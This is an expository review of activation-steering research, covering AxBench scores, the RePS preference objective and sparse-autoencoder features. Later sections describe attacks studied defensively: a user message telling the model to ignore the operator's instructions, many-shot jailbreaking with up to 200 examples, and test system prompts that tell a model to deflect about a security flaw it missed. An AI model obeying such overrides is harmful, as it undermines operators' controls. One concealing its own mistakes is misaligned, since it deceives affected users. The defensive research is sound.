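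Other checks found higher agreement, though they measured different things. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with one human rater on 50 outputs, half of them from AxBench, and found agreement of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark with its own concepts and judging prompts, the judge's concept ratings correlated at 0.87 with human ratings on 432 samples. The correlation was 0.95 for the most specific concepts and 0.83 for the broadest. Vague concepts may therefore cause much of the disagreement, and many sparse-autoencoder feature labels are vague.

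Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish students, who tended to be more generous than GPT-4o mini on some ratings. The trial showed no clear bias for or against particular methods. They also collected mistakes by the judge. A model steered towards cavalry rewrote an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by adding one about a horse, and a model steered towards training, in the sense of exercise, drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy". The judge gave both responses 0 for the concept.

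Such mistakes matter less than they seem to. In three of the four failures that Jørgensen and Hansen print, including the house, the response also scored 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so its total would have been 0 with any concept rating. Only the cavalry response would have scored higher overall with a fairer concept rating.

GPT-4o mini wrote the training responses, wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline and rated the results. It may have given higher ratings to text in its own style, and the human check, at 30 responses per person, is too small to rule out an effect on the ranking.

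### Short answers and mismatched instructions

AxBench cuts each response off at 128 tokens, or about 100 English words. Many responses stop mid-sentence, so the judge's instructions call the text a fragment. The limit reduces the amount of text to generate and judge, since each concept needs many responses at many factors. But the scores don't measure whether a model drifts away from the concept or starts repeating itself after that point. The short limit could favour LoReFT in particular, since its effect may weaken over long outputs.

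The training instructions also differ from the test instructions. GPT-4o mini sorts each concept into one of three genres: text, code or maths. The training instructions for text concepts come from Dolly, a collection of general requests. Those for code concepts come from a collection of Python exercises, and those for maths concepts come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. All test instructions come from AlpacaEval.

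A vector for a concept about error handling may therefore be trained on Python programs and then used to steer a history of Walt Disney towards error handling. Prompting avoids this mismatch because it uses no training data. The mismatch may explain part of prompting's lead on code and maths concepts, but the overall scores do not measure how much.

Mismatched instructions in the data may also explain some of the poor results for difference of means. In their later paper on improved steering, Wu and colleagues note that the responses with the concept answer a different set of instructions from those without it. The subtraction can therefore leave behind differences between the instructions, unlike with the matched pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. Wu and colleagues added matching responses without the concept so that they could train on pairs.

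### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

The weak showing of sparse autoencoders drew a reply in May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the features were better than their labels. Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, they matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". The procedure works as follows:

1. For each feature and each post, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
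2. Predict that a post has a given tag if this share is above a threshold.
3. Score each pairing of a feature and a tag by how well the predictions match the real tags, with a correction for how common the tag is.
4. Drop rare tags and features that seem to have little influence on the output, then keep the 50 best pairs.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, using the tags as the concepts and AxBench's ratings as the score. The features scored below prompting, though on several forums they came close to the score AxBench reports for LoRA.

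Better labels were only part of the reason, because the selected features still steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups. Some features evidently influence the output much more than others, and AxBench's average includes many weak ones.

However, the LoRA comparison is not direct, because AxBench's LoRA score comes from other layers and from concepts with longer and often vaguer labels. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts for any method. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on them.

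They also chose the steering strength differently, testing 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each feature. *AxBench* chose a strength for each concept in its main results and used a constant one only when tuning the training settings, although they describe it as using one strength for all features. Choosing strengths feature by feature therefore cannot explain the improvement, but having more responses to choose from may have helped.

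The reply shows that sparse-autoencoder features can steer a model. But its procedure starts from the features and keeps the tags that fit them best, whereas an operator starts from a concept and may find no good feature for it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the sparse autoencoders available for that model. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label is right.

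## May 2025: training on preferences in both directions

A plain steering vector trained only on the language-modelling loss ranked last in AxBench. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training objective was the reason, because developers train chat models on human preferences between answers, whereas the steering methods had only learned to reproduce sample text. In May 2025, Wu and colleagues published Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which trains an edit on pairs of better and worse responses. BiPO does this too, but RePS drops BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model and uses different edits for adding and removing a concept. RePS narrowed the gap between steering vectors and prompting, although prompting still performed better on every model except the smallest.

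### The argument against a reference

According to Wu and colleagues, BiPO's comparison keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one, which discourages the unusual text that steering is often meant to produce. For example, a model rarely mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so a vector that makes it do so has to change the model's probabilities a lot.

Suppose an instruction has two possible responses: a steered response, which contains the concept, and an original response, which does not. The unsteered model gives the original response a log-probability of −40 and the steered response −120. A partly trained vector changes these to −60 and −100. Each log-probability has moved by 20 in the right direction, so the quantity g in BiPO's loss is 40. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(4) = 0.02, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss can fall very little further,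 even though the original response is still e⁴⁰ times as likely as the steered one.

Wu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about why BiPO fails at drastic changes. They did not test it by removing only the reference from BiPO.

### The positive term

For each concept, RePS trains on 72 pairs, each made up of a steered and an original response to the same instruction. The steered responses come from AxBench, and the model to be steered writes the original ones. In one pair, the concept is biochemical compounds and the instruction is to explain what a fixed asset is in finance. The steered response likens fixed assets to proteins and nucleic acids, while the original gives a textbook definition.

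Let x be the instruction, yᶜ the steered response and y the original. With the vector added to the activations, RePS computes

Δ⁺ = weight⁺ × (log p(yᶜ | x) ÷ tokens in yᶜ) − (log p(y | x) ÷ tokens in y)

Training tries to raise Δ⁺, which makes the steered response more likely and the original less likely.

The division by the number of tokens comes from *SimPO* (2024), in which Meng, Xia and Chen fine-tuned models on preferences without a reference model. It gives an average per token, so a response does not score lower merely for being longer. If the original response has 40 tokens, its score of −40 becomes −1, and if the steered response has 60, its score of −120 becomes −2.

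The weight depends on how unlikely the steered response is for the unsteered model, whose probabilities are written p₀ here:

weight⁺ = max(log p₀(y | x) − log p₀(yᶜ | x), 1)

For the pair above, the difference is −40 − (−120) = 80, so the weight is 80. If the steered response had been as likely as the original, the difference would have been 0 and the weight 1.

Before steering has any effect, Δ⁺ is 80 × (−2) − (−1) = −159. Suppose the vector then raises the steered response's average by 0.5, to −1.5, and lowers the original's by 0.5, also to −1.5. Δ⁺ rises to 80 × (−1.5) − (−1.5) = −118.5, an improvement of 40.5. The steered response accounts for 40 of this and the original for 0.5.

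Despite its name, RePS therefore still uses the unsteered model, but only to set a fixed weight for each pair. It never subtracts the unsteered model's log-probabilities from the steered model's, so the loss cannot become small just because the steered response is likelier than before. The weight is not corrected for length, so longer steered responses, which tend to have lower total log-probabilities, tend to get larger weights.

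### The negative term and the nulling edit

The same vector also has to work for removing the concept. Where BiPO subtracts the vector, RePS uses a nulling edit, which removes whatever positive amount of the vector the activation contains:

new h = h − (max(0, h · v) ÷ |v|²) × v

With the vector (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, so the edit subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and gives (0, 4). The activation (−3, 4) has a dot product of −3, which the edit replaces with 0, so it subtracts nothing and the activation is unchanged.

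Removing the direction in the ordinary way would turn both activations into (0, 4), which would push the second towards the concept. Subtracting the vector with a factor of 2 would give (1, 4) and (−5, 4), which leaves some of the concept in the first and changes the second needlessly. Wu and colleagues took the idea for the nulling edit from a 2003 document search method that removes an unwanted meaning from a query.

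With the nulling edit active, RePS computes a second difference in which the original response is the preferred one:

Δ⁻ = weight⁻ × (log p(y | x) ÷ tokens in y) − (log p(yᶜ | x) ÷ tokens in yᶜ)

Its weight is max(log p₀(yᶜ | x) − log p₀(y | x), 1). For the example pair this is max(−80, 1) = 1, and it is usually 1 because steered responses are usually the less likely ones. Each training step then goes as follows:

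1. Draw a steering factor at random, add the vector at that strength, and compute Δ⁺.
2. Apply the nulling edit with the same vector, and compute Δ⁻.
3. Compute the loss, −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), and move the vector a small step in the direction that lowers it.

In the example, the positive term of the loss starts at about 159. If the nulling edit leaves the two averages at −1 and −2, Δ⁻ is 1 and the negative term is 0.31. Raising the steered response's average by 0.1 lowers the positive term by 8, whereas the same rise under the nulling edit changes the negative term by less than 0.03. For a pair like this, the positive term almost completely determines how the vector changes. Wu and colleagues tried training without the negative term and rejected it after tests on a few concepts, but they give no scores for that version.

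The nulling edit needs a single direction, which LoRA and LoReFT do not have. For those methods, RePS trains the negative case with negative steering factors instead.

### Sampling the steering factor

Earlier methods usually trained a vector at a factor of 1 and changed the strength only afterwards. RePS draws the factor at random during training, from the even numbers between 2 and 20 for Gemma 2 and from values ten times as large for Gemma 3. After training, the operator can also steer with higher factors, up to 50 for Gemma 2 and 400 for Gemma 3.

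Wu and colleagues found that their learned vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and they chose these factors so that factor times length would roughly match the typical length of an activation in the model. A vector much shorter than the activation it is added to has little effect. At a factor of 1, the vector has to grow to a useful length through many small training steps. At a factor of 10, each change in the vector moves the activation ten times as far.

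When Wu and colleagues tried different batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths, steering scores varied much less with sampled factors than without them. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that language-modelling vectors with a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.072 on Gemma 2 2B at layer 10 and 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. With sampled factors, they scored 0.663 and 0.788. The low scores come from AxBench's original experiments, which also used different training settings, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

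Sampling the factor at random does not seem to be essential. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the factor together with the vector, giving the factor a large starting value and its own learning rate. This raised the scores of vectors trained with a language-modelling objective to 0.736 and 0.821. With a preference objective like that of RePS, joint training gave 0.769 and 0.886, compared with 0.756 and 0.892 for RePS with sampled factors. The main benefit may therefore come from training at a suitable strength. Training the factor also saves work, because RePS still needs AxBench's search for the best factor, which takes 140 responses for every new concept.

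### Steering scores

Wu and colleagues trained vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with each objective and scored them as AxBench does. LoRA and LoReFT had rank 4 and edited four layers, while each vector edited one. The language-modelling versions also used sampled factors. They left BiPO out of the Gemma 3 tests because it had done so badly on Gemma 2.

| Method and objective | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
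|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
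| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The 2B and 9B models are Gemma 2 and the 12B and 27B models are Gemma 3, and scores are not directly comparable between the two families. For Gemma 3, Wu and colleagues used 100 concepts instead of 500 and allowed responses of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, because prompting scored best at that length. They also rebuilt the training data to remove AxBench's mismatch between training and test instructions. The rise in the RePS vector's score from 0.892 on the 9B model to 1.269 on the 27B model could therefore have several causes besides model size.

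RePS beat the language-modelling loss in 16 of the 18 comparisons, including all six for vectors. The margins for vectors were larger on Gemma 2 (0.104 on the 9B model at layer 20) than on Gemma 3 (0.011 on the 12B model and 0.041 on the 27B). Every score comes from a single training seed. In a separate check, three runs that differed only in random seed had maximum scores within 0.05 of one another. So the evidence for RePS is fairly good on Gemma 2 but weak on Gemma 3.

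Prompting no longer scored highest in every setting. On the 2B model, the RePS vector beat it at layer 10, and LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat it at both layers. Prompting still always led on the larger models. The best vectors scored about 83% as high as prompting on the 9B, 12B and 27B models, so the relative gap did not narrow as model size increased.

Most of the improvement over AxBench's best vector, ReFT-r1, came from using a plain vector with sampled factors and new training settings, not from preference training. On the public leaderboard of *AxBench*, prompting averages 0.894 over the four Gemma 2 sets, RePS 0.720 and ReFT-r1 0.543. The plain vectors, trained with the language-modelling objective and shown in the table above, average 0.650. They account for 0.107 of the 0.177 gain, and the RePS objective adds the remaining 0.070.

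The comparison with BiPO has a similar problem, because BiPO was trained at a fixed factor of 1, while RePS and the language-modelling loss used sampled factors. Wu and colleagues say they chose BiPO's factors to suit it, but language-modelling vectors trained at a factor of 1 also scored close to zero. BiPO's low scores may therefore be due as much to the training factor as to the reference model. RePS also differs from BiPO in its length correction, weight and negative edit, and no experiment separates the effects of these changes.

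LoRA and LoReFT fell behind the simpler vector on the larger models. Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search of training settings might have helped. They say that LoReFT on the 27B model needed too much compute to tune properly and that they excluded it, but they still print scores for it. Those scores, 0.129 and 0.436, are therefore weak evidence of what LoReFT can do.

Each pairing of a method with an objective got 72 tuning runs on Gemma 2 and 168 on Gemma 3. All these runs used three concepts: online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal cases. Wu and colleagues had picked them from ten candidates by training RePS vectors and keeping the concepts whose scores best tracked the average, which could favour RePS slightly. They also noticed that leaving out the end-of-response marker during training raised the scores, and suspected that the judge preferred longer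 answers.

Wu and colleagues tried several refinements that made almost no difference: learning a separate strength for each token, switching the edit off after a set number of steps, and having a language model write extra training examples for the cases where steering had failed.

A later test on another model family supports the preference objective. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained vectors for 100 concepts on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, where RePS scored 0.947, compared with 0.798 for the language-modelling loss and 1.060 for prompting. Its lead of 0.149 over the language-modelling loss is larger than any for vectors on Gemma. In his July 2025 blog post *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu, one of the two lead researchers behind RePS, still described representation steering as behind prompting on AxBench, but he saw a stronger case for RePS in suppression.

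### Suppressing a concept

In the suppression test, GPT-4o mini rewrites ordinary instructions so that they ask for a concept, and the operator tries to keep that concept out of the answers. The rewritten instructions do not tell the model to disregard the operator. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a system prompt that tells the model to avoid the concept. For steering, the operator applies the vector trained to add the concept, but with a negative factor.

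The suppression score is the same harmonic mean as before, but with 2 minus the concept rating in place of the concept rating. A response rated 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency has a reversed concept rating of 2 and a score of 1.5.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
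| Vector, language modelling | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting scored highest in every column, with 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model. An operator whose users only ask for the unwanted content would therefore do better with a written instruction. The argument for using vectors to suppress content applies only when users also try to override that instruction.

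RePS was slightly worse than the language-modelling loss on all four Gemma 2 sets but better on both Gemma 3 models, by 0.123 and 0.091. The Gemma 2 result is surprising because only RePS has a term that trains the vector for removal. The weights may leave this negative term with little influence. Another possible reason is that RePS trains removal with the nulling edit, which stops at zero, whereas this test subtracts the vector, which pushes the activation past zero. A vector trained for the first edit may not work as well with the second.

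### Similar vectors, different failures

Wu and colleagues say more work is needed to understand why RePS beats the language-modelling loss. For the same concept, the two objectives produce vectors with high cosine similarities, so they point in nearly the same direction. The vectors also favour similar output tokens when converted directly into token scores.

At high strength, though, the vectors fail in different ways. Wu and colleagues asked a model which herbs can be dried while steering it towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences with a factor of 40. Both answers were useless, but the RePS vector produced loosely connected phrases such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight", while the language-modelling vector produced mostly commas and repeated short words. They report the same pattern for all concepts and suggest that RePS vectors encode something about whole sequences,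 while language-modelling vectors are closer to individual words. Consistent with this, the language-modelling vectors were better at detecting concepts in text. But the judge's fluency ratings followed similar trends for both kinds of vector, so the evidence that they fail differently comes from reading the outputs.

The RePS weight may explain why the vectors are so similar. With a weight of 80, the positive term is close to 80 times the average language-modelling loss on the steered response, and it only slightly discourages the original response. RePS and language-modelling training therefore have nearly the same objective and should produce similar vectors.

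Small differences in direction could still matter at high strength. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, about 31% of the second vector's length is at right angles to the first. For a vector of length 25 and a factor of 40, that part has a length of about 310, which is about as long as the whole edit at a factor of 12. Cosine similarity also does not measure length, so the same factor may steer harder with one vector than with the other. Matching the lengths first would make the comparison fairer, but Wu and colleagues do not describe doing so.

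Low cosine similarity between steering vectors does not necessarily mean that they differ in effectiveness. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three refusal vectors for each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One came from difference of means, one from the language-modelling loss and one from the positive half of RePS. The vectors for each model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but all three worked about equally well. When each was subtracted in turn from Gemma's activations, the model answered 80%, 84% and 80% of 100 harmful requests.

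Cheng and colleagues then looked for each vector's circuit, the connections between parts of the model that carry the steering effect. For difference of means, about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. Circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. Quite different vectors can therefore act on a model in much the same way.

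Cheng and colleagues' training data may have increased the overlap. They steered the model with the difference-of-means vector to get compliant answers to harmful requests, so the two trained vectors learned partly from those steered answers.

Cheng and colleagues also multiplied a term in the RePS weight by a small constant. They tried only 0.02 and 0.00001, and chose the first for Gemma and the second for Llama. Either constant would reduce the weight of 80 in the earlier example to less than 2, making the original response matter much more in training. That fits the idea that the large weight keeps RePS vectors close to language-modelling ones, but does not establish it, because they also left out the negative term and studied a different behaviour. Training RePS on AxBench's concepts with several weights would test the idea directly.

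## May 2025: learned vectors tested against users who override instructions

In the suppression test, when users asked for the unwanted content but never told the model to ignore the operator, a written instruction suppressed it better than a vector did. Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which users tried to cancel the operator's instruction. In that experiment, the best RePS vectors did far better than written instructions on the three larger models. On the smallest model, the two performed about equally well, and at some layers the vector did worse than an instruction placed before the user's message.

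### Twenty rules that a program can check

Wu and colleagues collected 20 rules about the form of an answer, modelled on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The rules cover behaviours such as writing only in capital letters, answering only in Spanish, using emojis and giving telephone numbers. The operator wants the model to avoid these behaviours even when a user asks for them.

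As in the suppression test, the defence was either a vector for the behaviour, applied with a negative factor, or a system prompt against the behaviour, which here sometimes included examples. Wu and colleagues placed the prompt either before the user's message (prepended) or after it (appended). They appended it to strengthen the defence, since the operator's instructions then come last.

The requests again asked for the unwanted behaviour. In one example, the user asked for an explanation, in capitals only, of how to wrap a present. With the vector applied, Gemma 3 12B wrote the guide in normal mixed case but still introduced it as "using all capital letters".

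A program rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how fully it follows the unwanted rule. This rating replaces the language model's concept rating in the suppression score.

| Unwanted rule | The program's rating |
|---|---|
| Only capital letters | Twice the share of words in capitals |
| Exclamation marks | 0.5 for each mark, up to 2 |
| Only Spanish | 2 if a language detector identifies Spanish, otherwise 0 |
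| Several telephone numbers | 2 for one number or more, otherwise 0 |
| Only passive sentences | 2 for one passive verb or more, otherwise 0 |
| Only lowercase letters | Twice the share of lowercase words |

Programs are more consistent than a language-model judge, but some of these checks are too strict. An answer with a single passive verb gets the worst possible rating, although it does not consist "only" of passive sentences. The past-tense check has the same fault. A normal English answer, in which perhaps nine words in ten are lowercase, gets 1.8 on the lowercase check. This reverses to 0.2, so even with full marks for fluency and the instruction, the answer scores 3 ÷ (5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A vector that overshot and produced capitals would score higher than a sensible answer.

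On the 12B model, the vectors worked well against other languages, emojis and exclamation marks, and less well against the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first group differs more from the model's usual output, which provides a stronger training signal. The strict checks may also explain part of the pattern.

### The override

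In the first attack, the user demands the unwanted format and tells the model to ignore any instruction against it. The table gives suppression scores for the two Gemma 3 models, with and without this override.

| Defence | 12B, no override | 12B, override | 27B, no override | 27B, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepended instruction | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Appended instruction | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
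| Vector, language modelling | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The override reduced the RePS vector's score by 21% on the 12B model and 24% on the 27B model. It reduced the prepended instruction's score by 44% and 64%, and the appended instruction's score by about 80% on both models.

The vectors outscored the prepended instructions on rules even before users tried to override them, whereas the instructions had scored higher on AxBench concepts. The order reversed because the instructions did worse on rules, while the RePS vector scored about the same in both tests. On the 12B model, the prepended instruction dropped from 1.297 for concepts to 0.769 for rules, while the vector scored 1.035 and 1.104. One likely reason is that users in the rule test explicitly demand a specific format, which directly conflicts with the operator's instruction.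 Because the vectors already led, the override accounts for only part of their lead under attack. The RePS vector's lead over the prepended instruction grew from 0.335 without the override to 0.443 with it on the 12B model, and from 0.186 to 0.459 on the 27B model.

Appending the prompt was the better placement without the override but the worse one with it. The attack's wording may explain this, since the example that Wu and colleagues print tells the model to ignore the instructions that come next, which is where the appended prompt is.

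Wu and colleagues observe that the override works better on larger models. They think a model that follows instructions well also follows an instruction to ignore the others. The prepended instruction's scores fit this explanation. They fall from 0.774 on the 2B model to 0.561 on the 9B, 0.427 on the 12B and 0.275 on the 27B. However, the two smaller models belong to an older family, so size is not the only difference.

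Wu and colleagues also joined the system prompt containing the text defence to the user's text, so the model had to tell the two apart mainly by wording and position. Some developers train their models to give the operator's messages priority over the user's. An instruction might be harder to override in such a model, but this experiment did not compare steering with that defence.

### The choice of layer

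Wu and colleagues conclude that steering was more robust than prompting on all four models. They tested two layers in each Gemma 2 model, and there the conclusion holds only for the earlier layer.

| Model and layer | Prepended, no override | Prepended, override | RePS vector, no override | RePS vector, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 1.039 | 0.808 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.983 | 0.557 |
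| 9B, layer 20 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 1.124 | 0.952 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.960 | 0.518 |

The instruction has one score per model because it does not involve a layer. The vector scored below the instruction at layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model. Vectors trained on the language-modelling loss also scored below the instruction at these layers (0.428 and 0.542, respectively) and at layer 10 of the 2B model (0.750).

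Even the RePS vector's win on the 2B model is doubtful. Its margin of 0.034 is smaller than the differences of up to 0.05 between random seeds in the steering test. With 20 rules, a rise of 0.68 in a single rule's score could also produce that margin. On the 9B model, the vector's lead of 0.391 at layer 20 is far too large for seed differences to explain.

This would be hard to detect in an ordinary test, because without the override the vector scored almost as well at layer 20 of the 2B model as at layer 10. With the override, the score fell by 43% at layer 20 and by 22% at layer 10. The same happened on the 9B model, with drops of 46% at layer 31 and 15% at layer 20. An operator who sees similar scores in normal use and picks a layer for convenience could end up with a much weaker defence.

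Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may be that a vector added late has fewer layers left in which to affect the output, and that the earlier layers have already processed the user's demand. But they tested only two layers in each of two models, which is too few to confirm this.

For Gemma 3, they report results from only one layer per model, layer 22 for the 12B and layer 24 for the 27B. They chose these from seven candidates by how well vectors added a concept, which they note varies drastically between layers. The large leads on Gemma 3 therefore come from layers where steering was already known to work well.

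### Gaps in the test

Wu and colleagues chose the steering factors from the test without the override and kept them for the attack. This counts in the vectors' favour because the defence wasn't tuned to the attack. A higher factor might have held up even better but made the text less fluent. However, the vectors also had an advantage over the instruction, because Wu and colleagues searched for good factors but not for the most effective wording.

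The attack was much better suited to defeating instructions than vectors, since telling the model to ignore the operator's text has no obvious effect on an edit to the activations. An equally fair test of steering would search for wording that moves the activations back towards the unwanted behaviour, and Wu and colleagues don't report one. They say they follow the set-up of the paper that introduced PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, but they describe no rewriting of their own. Their result is therefore best read as a test against fixed messages. Researchers began to optimise attacks against steered models in 2026.

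The rules also have nothing to do with harm, so Gemma's safety training gives the model no reason to resist a user who asks for capital letters against the operator's wishes. Format is probably also an easy target for a vector, since the wrong language or capital letters show up in almost every token, whereas dangerous instructions can be spread over a long answer made of harmless-looking words. Good results on emojis are therefore weak evidence of how well the vectors would work against requests for weapons or malware.

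Each score again comes from a single training seed. Wu and colleagues tested only plain vectors in this experiment, although they had also trained LoRA and LoReFT with RePS. They measured suppression only on requests for the unwanted format and do not report whether the vector worsens answers to other requests, which would be the equivalent of over-refusal for this kind of rule.

### Two hundred bad examples

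The second attack is many-shot jailbreaking, published in 2024. The user fills the prompt with questions and answers in which every answer shows the unwanted behaviour, then asks a final question. Language models tend to continue a pattern they have just read, and this tendency grows with the number of examples. Wu and colleagues tested the attack only on Gemma 3 12B, with up to 200 examples, and compared the RePS vector with four text defences, including prepended and appended ones.

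As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than the prepended instruction and about as well as the appended one. More examples did not further reduce fluency or the rating for following instructions. Appending the instruction worked better than prepending it here, although it had worked worse against the simple override. A prepended instruction is thousands of tokens away from the answer, while an appended one comes right before it.

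Wu and colleagues state on their conference poster that steering outperforms system prompts as the context grows. This is true of prepended prompts, but the poster omits that steering tied with appended ones. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu likewise presented RePS as resistant to jailbreaks that defeat prompting.

Wu and colleagues report that models often repeat an appended instruction before answering, though they give no rate. In their example, Gemma 3 27B acknowledges the ban on capitals and promises to respect it before getting to the wrapping instructions. This is another drawback of appending an instruction if the operator wants to keep it secret. A vector contains no text that the model could repeat, although a user can still guess a rule from the model's behaviour.

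Because the prompts were so long, Wu and colleagues steered only the last 100 tokens before the answer and the answer itself. The model therefore processed almost all the bad examples with its activations unchanged, and attention could still carry information from them to the answer. The vector worked anyway, which suggests that an operator need not steer the whole prompt, but the result does not show what doing so would have done.

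Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to think about how long such protection lasts. They measured how likely a model was to answer yes-or-no questions in the manner of a given persona, such as a narcissist, while they varied both the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a difference-of-means vector. They found that the two effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

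log odds of the behaviour = starting value + effect of steering + effect of the examples

The odds are the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. The effect of steering is proportional to the steering factor, while the effect of the examples grows more slowly than their number. This model, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, predicted probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98.

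Suppose the log odds start at −4, a probability of about 2%, and N examples add √N. Sixteen examples bring the log odds to 0 and the probability to 50%. If a vector adds another −4, it takes 64 examples to reach 50%. At 200 examples the log odds are −8 + 14.1 = 6.1, and the probability is over 99%. Under these assumptions, a fixed vector delays the attack, but the attacker can overcome it with a longer prompt.

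Wu and colleagues' vector held up at 200 examples, so its effect was evidently large enough for that length, at least for their rules. The sum gives no reason to expect it to hold at every length. The account also may not carry over, because Bigelow and colleagues studied one-word answers about personality, not the format of a whole text. If it does, a vector and an appended instruction might protect better together than either does alone. Panickssery and colleagues saw such a gain from combining a vector with an instruction, but they did not test it against an attacker. Wu and colleagues report no test of the combination.

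### When the system prompt is the attack

Later work tested steering against hostile instructions in other ways. In *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), a steered Gemma 2 9B answers multiple-choice questions with a system prompt that supports the target behaviour, one that opposes it, or none. Under all three conditions, the paper's method gave the target answer a higher probability than simpler steering or no steering did for nearly all behaviours, and tied where the scores had no room to rise. However, a higher probability for one answer option is much weaker evidence than suppression in free text.

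Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used free text and larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. Here the attack is the system prompt, which gives the model a role, describes a mistake the model made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about it. The vector comes from a probe trained to separate honest answers from dishonest ones in 50 such scenarios.

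The study compared adding the vector to every token with two methods that edit only the tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary. On 112 new scenarios, the best settings brought Llama's honesty, as rated by another language model, to about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. In a second test, on dismissive replies to distressed users, compassion rose to between 71 and 78.

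The choice of layer also mattered here. Honesty peaked with steering around layer 26 of Llama's 80. In the compassion test, strong steering of every token worked best at layer 29 but badly damaged coherence beyond layer 30.

Herbster and colleagues also tested conversations of 5 or 10 turns, whereas Wu and colleagues tested single messages. The steered model stayed honest or compassionate with the two selective methods, but adding the vector to every token made it repeat itself a lot, both within and across replies. A single-message test could miss the repetition across replies, which can make a long chat tiresome.

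These results extend the case for steering to a 70-billion-parameter model, but the test conditions favoured steering more than Wu and colleagues' did. The probe was trained on the same kind of dishonest system prompt that the test used. Herbster and colleagues also chose the layer and strength with the hostile prompt in place, while Wu and colleagues chose their factors without the attack. The only baselines are the unsteered model with an honest system prompt and with a dishonest one, so it is unclear whether a second instruction demanding honesty would have worked as well.

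### A style the user tries to switch off

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's jargon example, published in November 2026 and run on Gemma 3 12B, also tests whether users can override instructions. When the user demanded plain English, the model stopped following the written instruction to use jargon, but the steering still had its effect. This test reverses Wu and colleagues' setup, because the operator adds jargon and the user tries to remove it. The vector was a difference of means computed from 200 pairs of plain and jargon-filled answers, so the result adds no evidence about trained vectors in particular.

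The steered answer is almost unreadable, and the printed part breaks off before the model has solved anything. The override clearly failed to restore plain English, but the example does not show that the model could still answer correctly when the steering and the override conflicted. In their main experiments, Ngo and Chattopadhyay stopped steering towards jargon after 150 tokens of output. If they did the same here, the demand for plain English might have taken effect later in the answer.

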